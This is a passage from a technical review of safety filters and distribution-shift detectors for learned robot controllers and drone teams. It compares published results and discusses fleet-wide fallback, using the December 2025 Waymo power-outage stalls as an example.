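The distilled policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without the filter. These covered six settings, two of which had only one robot. Each setting had 300 episodes, so the true collision rate in any one of them could still be as high as 1%. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. They cut through narrow gaps where the local policies waited.

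Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL for single robots. When it was adapted to teams, collisions occurred in 5% to 44% of the three-robot episodes with local sensing. This result is weak evidence about the effect of removing the filter. In the settings with four obstacles, the robots reached at most 13% of their goals even with the filter on, so training had already failed there.

Gadipudi and colleagues then took policies trained with three robots and ran them on larger teams in the same 10-metre square, this time with robots that control their acceleration. With up to eight robots, no episode had a collision. With sixteen, fewer than 1% of episodes had a collision when the robots started from random positions, and 7.0% did when all robots had to cross the middle of a circle. With twenty robots and random starts, 3.3% of episodes had a collision, and more than 99% of the robots reached their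 goals.

Robot density probably explains much of this. Each robot senses others within 3 metres, so robots spread evenly over the square would have about two neighbours each in a team of eight and about five in a team of twenty. In training, no robot had more than two neighbours.

The policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot at every team size, while the joint filter's time grew from 0.3 milliseconds for three robots to 16.9 for twenty. Even the longest time fits within the control period, so communication may be the larger burden. Neither burden is a reason to remove a filter that runs separately on each robot, as the decentralised pairwise filters do.

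Gadipudi and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time to find out which part matters. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision and, after the slash, the share of robots that reached their goals. All results are without a filter.

| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| IQL and filter imitation | 0.0% / 93.4% | 7.0% / 99.6% |
| Filter imitation only | 0.0% / 93.2% | 2.0% / 92.6% |
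| SAC and filter imitation | 0.0% / 95.4% | 13.0% / 99.6% |
| IQL only | 8.0% / 99.9% | 100% / 99.9% |
| SAC only | 98.3% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |

Training the policy to imitate the filter near collisions makes it possible to remove the filter after training. Learning only from executed commands also helps, but without the imitation it fails completely in the larger team. Reinforcement learning gets more of the sixteen robots to their goals but causes more collisions.

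The weight on imitation had a similar effect. Raising it from 10 to 100 cut the collision rate with sixteen robots from 36% to 1.3%, but every tested setting in that range had zero collisions with three robots. Testing in the training conditions therefore couldn't distinguish a policy that would fail in a third of crowded episodes from one that would rarely fail.

On real Crazyflie drones, 17 of 18 flights without a filter ended with every drone at its goal and no contact. Two of these had five drones and the rest had three. In the remaining flight, two drones touched in a tight opening between obstacles. Gadipudi and colleagues traced the contact to the policy's own commands rather than the drones' tracking errors, so it is the kind of mistake a run-time filter is meant to correct. One failure in 18 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 24%. The flights were also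 slow, with top speeds scaled down to less than 0.4 metres per second in each direction, and a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions.

### Keeping the filter on

SAFTER, Cinun and Hu's backup filter, checks whether a robot can still stop, and it stays on after training. In the tests described earlier, its success rate fell from 98.8% on the mildest of the three unfamiliar maps to 61.4% on the hardest. On two real layouts, the robot reached the goal in about three quarters of its trials.

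Cinun and Hu also switched the filter off, but only on the training maps. SAFTER's failure rate rose from 0.3% to 4.9%. The failure rate of their version of CBF-RL barely changed (9.3% with its filter and 9.8% without), so it had learned not to need the filter. But it still failed more often than SAFTER did without one, so a policy that doesn't need its filter isn't necessarily very safe.

Keeping the filter on also can't make up for poor training, as an experiment with SAFTER shows. To improve the policy, the training algorithm has to work out how a change in the proposed command would change the executed one. SAFTER calculates this using the filter's exact derivative. Cinun and Hu compared it with a version that assumes every change in the proposed command carries through the correction unaltered. Both versions used the same filter in training and in the tests, and Cinun and Hu tried each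 with and without a penalty for corrections.

| Derivative of the correction | Penalty for corrections | Success, low shift | Success, medium shift | Success, high shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Exact | No | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Ignored | Yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| Ignored | No | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

Ignoring the derivative cut success on the least familiar map from 61.4% to 6.2%. The earlier numerical example may explain why. The policy proposed 1 metre per second forwards, and the filter changed this to 0.6 forwards and 0.2 sideways. Suppose the critic scores faster motion higher. If training ignores the derivative, each update pushes the proposal straight ahead and the filter cancels most of the change, so repeated updates make the proposals increasingly unsafe. Using the exact derivative removes the part of each update that the filter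 would cancel, so the proposal moves mostly sideways, along the edge of what is safe.

More surprisingly, removing the penalty for corrections raised success on the medium- and high-shift maps and lowered the failure rate on all three maps, from 38.6% to 20.6% on the hardest. CBF-RL uses a similar penalty to prepare a policy to run without a filter. If the filter will stay in place, penalizing corrections may do more harm than good, although one ablation on three maps is weak evidence for a general rule.

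In these tests, a policy could also succeed more often yet be less safe. On the low-shift map, dropping the penalty lowered success from 98.8% to 95.6% but also lowered failures from 1.2% to 0.2%. In the remaining 4.2% of cases, robots ran out of time. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, the SAC policy got every robot to its goal, but there were collisions in almost every episode.

### Which choice suits which robots

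Removing the filter makes most sense when engineers know the site and can reproduce its layouts and crowding in training, and when the only filter good enough for the team needs a central computer or constant communication, as with a fleet of small drones in a mapped hall. A single robot that must work in unfamiliar buildings has much less to gain from removal, because a filter like SAFTER's is fast and needs no data from other robots, and its added protection matters most in conditions that training covered least.

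Engineers can keep the filter even after training a policy to propose safe commands. Yang and colleagues got their best result from a policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward, and run with the filter on. Engineers could likewise give each distilled drone its own simple pairwise filter, which would need no central computer.

None of these studies compares the same policy with and without its filter under a substantial change of conditions. Yang and colleagues compared them on random layouts of a familiar kind, and Cinun and Hu on the training maps. Gadipudi and colleagues tested larger teams, but only with the filter off. A direct test would run one distilled policy in a crowded hall, with heavier loads and on new floor plans, using no filter, a filter on each robot, or the joint filter. Collisions would be counted separately from late arrivals. If per-robot filters cut the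 collision rate among twenty robots from 3.3% to 1%, about 600 episodes per filter setup would probably be enough to detect the difference.

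## Whether a robot can tell that its safety guarantee no longer holds

Suppose a delivery robot designed for bins of up to 30 kilograms picks up one that weighs 45. It now needs more room to brake than its designers allowed for, so its safety guarantee no longer holds. If the robot detects this, it can slow down, or stop and ask for help. Otherwise it will drive as usual among people who trust the guarantee.

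Researchers who favour run-time correction need the robot to detect when its safety guarantee no longer holds. Their filters widen the safety margin only after the measurements change, and a fallback, such as braking to a halt, needs a trigger. Researchers who favour worst-case guarantees try to avoid relying on detection by covering the change in advance, and they accept a more cautious robot as a result. They still need to detect when conditions reach the edge of the uncertainty set, the range of conditions the guarantee covers. This is easier because the limits are stated quantities that engineers can measure, for example by weighing a bin, whereas no instrument directly measures whether a situation resembles the training data.

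Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should judge how well the whole robot copes with unfamiliar conditions, not just how well one learned component does. By that standard, an alarm is useful only if the robot can still act on it. If the alarm comes $T$ seconds after the trouble starts, a robot with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$vT+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 1 metre per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, braking takes half a metre. A delay of half a second doubles that.

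### Disagreement among models

One common detector trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree where they had plenty of examples and to differ where they had few. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use five or ten such networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution $p_k$ for what follows a proposed command. They measure disagreement as

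$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose a block may fall left or right. If two networks both give each side a 50% chance, the two terms are equal and $u=0$, because the networks agree that the outcome is random. If one network is certain of left and the other of right, $u$ is about 0.69. The measure therefore separates a lack of training data from ordinary randomness.

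This detector can check a command before the robot carries it out, so its warning can come early. But it misses changes that don't appear in the networks' input. If the input contains only position and speed, a robot with a 45-kilogram bin looks the same as one with an empty bin, and the networks will all predict the same wrong braking distance. Networks trained on the same data can also share a mistake. The warning is likely to come late when something unfamiliar appears close by, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf.

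### Distance from the training data

Another approach measures how far the current input is from the nearest training example. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, point out that ensembles don't reliably become less certain as this distance grows. Their own method combines a network with splines, which are smooth curves anchored at selected training points, and its error bound widens with distance from the nearest anchor. The simplest bound of this kind is

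$$|\hat f(x)-f(x)|\ \le\ |\hat f(x_0)-f(x_0)|+(L+\hat L)\,\|x-x_0\|$$

where $f$ is the true function, $\hat f$ is the network and $x_0$ is the nearest training example. $L$ and $\hat L$ limit how steeply the two functions can change.

Suppose a network predicts braking distance from speed. Its fastest training example is at 1 metre per second, where its error is 2 centimetres, and the limits on steepness are 1.5 and 1. The bound on the error is 27 centimetres at 1.1 metres per second and just over a metre at 1.4, although the actual error at 1.4 might be less than a tenth of that. Now suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second with half its usual deceleration. The true braking distance doubles from half a metre to a metre, but the bound stays at 2 centimetres because the distance from the training data is zero. The bound misses the change because it assumes that $f$ has stayed the same.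 It also assumes that someone knows $L$.

Distance works best for changes that the robot can observe from far away, such as a narrowing aisle. It can also raise an alarm about a repainted wall that doesn't affect driving. Ataei and colleagues report that their method, which gives better error bounds, lowered the average collision rate in a multi-agent control experiment from 1.8% to 1.1%.

When the input is a camera image, designers usually measure the distance between a network's internal summaries of images, but two very different scenes can have nearly the same summary. Seo and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a simulated car and a world model, a network that predicts what the car's camera will record next. When the car heads into a region absent from the training data, the model predicts that it will jump back to a familiar, safe place, so a detector that checks only the predicted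 scene finds nothing unusual.

They compared several detectors on this car, which drives at a constant 1 metre per second. The training data were 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden region, so every failure lay outside the training data. The table shows how well a safety filter built on each detector classified states, and how many test runs stayed safe.

| Detector | Safe states judged safe | Unsafe states judged unsafe | Runs that stayed safe |
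|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, with randomness removed | 93.1% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Disagreement between average predictions | 88.8% | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| Largest predicted randomness | 78.5% | 88.1% | 79.0% |
| Rarity of the situation and command together | 98.1% | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Rarity of the situation alone | 99.3% | 56.2% | 64.0% |

The alarm threshold mattered as much as the choice of detector. When Seo and colleagues raised the best detector's threshold by 0.3, the detector identified only 44% of unsafe states. When they lowered the threshold by 0.3, the share of safe states classified as safe fell to 85%.

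### Prediction error

The third detector compares what the robot predicted with what it then measured. The comparison reveals a heavy bin or a gust of wind even when the scene looks familiar, but only after the change has affected the robot's motion. Weak brakes, for example, produce no prediction error until the robot brakes.

In the earlier braking example, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second brakes 0.6 metres from an obstacle. It expects to decelerate at 4 metres per second squared but decelerates at only 2.5. After a tenth of a second its speed is 1.75 metres per second instead of 1.6, an error that is easy to detect. By then it has 0.41 metres left and needs 0.61 to stop. Faster computing wouldn't help, because the collision was already unavoidable when braking began. A short test of the brakes when the robot picked up the bin would have revealed the problem in time.

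This detector can also miss slow changes. If engineers keep resetting the alarm threshold based on recent errors, the threshold rises along with the errors as a motor wears out. A fixed threshold avoids this but causes more false alarms when conditions vary in harmless ways.

Some shifts escape all three detectors. The dusty scanner described earlier produces no unusual prediction errors. Its readings also look like those from an ordinary, slightly wider aisle, so they are close to the training data and the networks may agree. When crowded aisles become more common, each one still looks familiar. Engineers can detect that change only by counting crowded aisles over many deliveries.

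### What a shift does to conformal margins

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin or an alarm threshold, assuming that old and new errors are exchangeable. A shift in conditions breaks this assumption, so a margin that was correct for the old conditions has no guarantee under the new ones. Suppose 5% of a robot's past errors exceeded 4 centimetres, 40% exceeded 2 centimetres, and the margin is set at 4 centimetres. If a heavy bin then doubles every error, 40% of new errors will exceed the margin instead of 5%.

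Pan and colleagues therefore give an error that is $k$ steps old a weight proportional to $\rho^k$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and always reserve more than $1-\rho$ of the total weight for an infinitely large error. With $\rho=0.9$ the reserve exceeds 10%, so a margin with a 5% failure rate would have to be infinite. That failure rate requires $\rho$ above 0.95, so at ten steps a second, errors from several seconds ago still affect the margin. Requiring high confidence therefore limits how quickly the robot can discount old errors. Weighting also reduces the loss of coverage after a shift but does not eliminate it, and the size of the reduction depends on how different the old errors are from the new ones.

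A method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 changes the permitted error rate instead. Let $\delta$ be the target rate and $\delta_t$ the rate used to set the margin at step $t$. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the new error exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the permitted rate and widens the margin, and each step without a miss narrows the margin slightly. The table shows three steps with $\delta=5\%$, $\gamma=0.02$ and, for simplicity, the same 99 recorded errors throughout.

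| Step | Permitted rate | Margin | New error | Next permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 95th smallest error | Exceeds the margin | 3.1% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 97th smallest | Exceeds the margin | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 99th smallest | Within the margin | 1.3% |

A third miss would have made the permitted rate negative and the margin infinite. No command would then pass the safety filter, and the robot would need a fallback.

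Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives the long-run guarantee:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t=\delta+\frac{\delta_1-\delta_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The permitted rate can't fall below $-\gamma$, because an infinite margin has no misses, so the rate rises again. In this example, there are therefore at most $0.05\,T+3.5$ misses in $T$ steps, or 53 in 1,000 steps, however the floor, the load or the wind changes.

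The result limits the average error rate but not the chance of an error at any particular step. Suppose the robot makes a critical braking decision every 20 steps, and the safety margin fails each time but holds on the other steps. Each failure lowers the permitted error rate from 5% to 3.1%, and the next 19 steps raise it back to 5%. The margin meets its target because it fails on only 5% of steps, but those steps include every critical braking decision.

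### Treating unfamiliar situations as obstacles

An alarm gives more protection if the robot avoids places where it would have to raise one. Seo and colleagues build this idea into a latent safety filter, which works on a world model's compressed summary of camera images, called the latent state. The filter uses the margin

$$\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where $z$ is the latent state, $\ell_{\text{known}}$ is negative for failures like those in the training data, $\epsilon$ is the alarm threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scale. The margin is also negative when disagreement $u$ exceeds the threshold. Reachability analysis inside the world model then finds the states from which the robot can still avoid both kinds of trouble.

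The researchers set the threshold using runs in familiar conditions. For a tower-building task with 30 such runs, they found the disagreement level that 10% of the steps in each run exceeded, sorted those 30 levels and chose the 28th smallest. A new familiar run then has at least a 90% chance that no more than 10% of its steps exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions only loosely, since a robot that halted the first time it exceeded the threshold might still halt in most runs. It doesn't limit how many dangers the detector misses. A stricter rule based on the highest disagreement in each run produced thresholds so high that the detector missed many unfamiliar steps.

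In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 random starts per method in the normal version. The harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Version | Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Normal | Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
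| Normal | Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Harder | None | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Harder | Known failures only | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Harder | Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 64% | 22% | 14% |

Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe cut failures by more than half in the harder version, but the arm still failed in about a fifth of runs. In the normal version, this filter intervened at 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the filter that covered only known failures.

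On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had each collapsed a tower of wooden blocks. The tower collapsed in 8% of replays with the full filter and in 82% with the filter for known failures. The test doesn't measure unnecessary interventions because it included only sequences that had failed. The full filter's advantage also depends on gaps in the training data. On the simulated car, the two filters classified states equally well once the training data included 500 random drives alongside the safe ones.

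If even the fallback command leads to high disagreement, the system halts and requests human help. In demonstrations, it kept working when a block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different, but Seo and colleagues report no detection rate. They also caution that the filter assumes the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances during operation. A tabletop arm can usually halt at once, so the results don't show whether a loaded vehicle would stop in time.

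### Fallback in a fleet

Suppose each delivery robot in a fleet of 1,000 raises one false alarm per 100 hours, so the fleet averages ten an hour. If a person needs six minutes to clear each alarm, an average of one robot is stopped at any time. If the alarms are independent, the chance that more than five robots are stopped at once is below 0.1%, so five operators would almost always be enough. But if a power cut or a faulty software update triggers every robot, all 1,000 may need help at once.

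A stopped robot also changes conditions for the others. If it halts in an aisle, it becomes an obstacle that the others may rarely have met in training, and it no longer follows the policy that their guarantees assume. The other robots' detectors may then stop them too.

A single event can cause many robots to request human help at once, as happened with Waymo's robotaxis during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, though they sometimes send a remote operator a request for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed responses and added to congestion, and Waymo paused its service.

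KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled for two minutes or more, and that Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. If all 70 had been on duty and each request had taken one minute, they would have needed about 21 minutes to clear 1,500 simultaneous requests. Stopping also created hazards. In videos described by Fortune (2025), some cars stopped in the middle of an intersection and other cars had to swerve around them. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters.

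Waymo's account supports only the narrower point that requests for help can work for one vehicle but overwhelm the people answering them when many vehicles send them at once. The lights really were out, so these weren't false alarms, and the account doesn't describe a general detector of distribution shift. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observed that some robotaxis blocked others, so operators might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent.

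Waymo has since changed its system so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. The company's Chinmay Jain explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars then don't need to ask for help at each dark traffic light. This removes much of the backlog, but a mistaken message could now relax the same check on every car.

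### Measuring whether the warning came in time

Research on robot arms has begun to measure when an alarm comes as well as whether it comes. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers reviewed recordings of robot tasks frame by frame, marked when each robot first clearly departed from its task, and plotted detection accuracy against the time of the alarm. This is more informative than accuracy alone, but by the time a person can identify a failure on video, it may be too late to prevent it.

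Other scoring rules give credit for late alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) tests detectors on 320 failed and 80 successful recorded runs, and counts any alarm raised at or after the marked start of the failure. The threshold for each task is the highest score in 19 successful runs, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 5%. With so few runs, there is about a 14% chance that the true rate for a given task is above 10%.

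*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports the average time to detection as a fraction of the longest run, and warns that a detector can score well on this measure by raising an alarm immediately in every run. The fraction can also make detection sound faster than it is. If the longest run lasts one minute, 5% is three seconds, in which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 3 metres.

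Detectors are harder to compare when some are used in combination. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one monitor to detect erratic actions and another to detect when a robot is making no progress. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate and either can trigger an alarm, the combined rate can be as high as 10%. A fair test would set every detector or combination of detectors to the same overall false-alarm rate.

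To answer this question for delivery robots, researchers could set each detector to raise one false alarm per 100 robot-hours in familiar conditions. About 300 robot-hours without an alarm would confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. They would then connect each detector to the robot's real brakes, introduce heavy bins, slippery floors, dusty scanners and dense crowds at random moments, and count how often the robot stopped safely.

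Detectors could rank in the opposite order if they were scored on the faults they catch in time to prevent a collision instead of on all the faults they catch. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a shelf a metre away when a fault begins, and it needs half a metre to brake. The alarm has to come within half a second. A detector that catches 95% of faults, but only 40% of them within that time, prevents fewer collisions than one that catches 70%, all within the half second.

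The researchers should also test a robot that has a wider uncertainty set instead of a detector, and record how much slower its deliveries are. If it avoids as many collisions as a robot with a detector and is only slightly slower, engineers have little reason to rely on detection for those changes. The researchers should then repeat the test with a whole fleet, triggering some changes in one robot at a time and others in all the robots at once.
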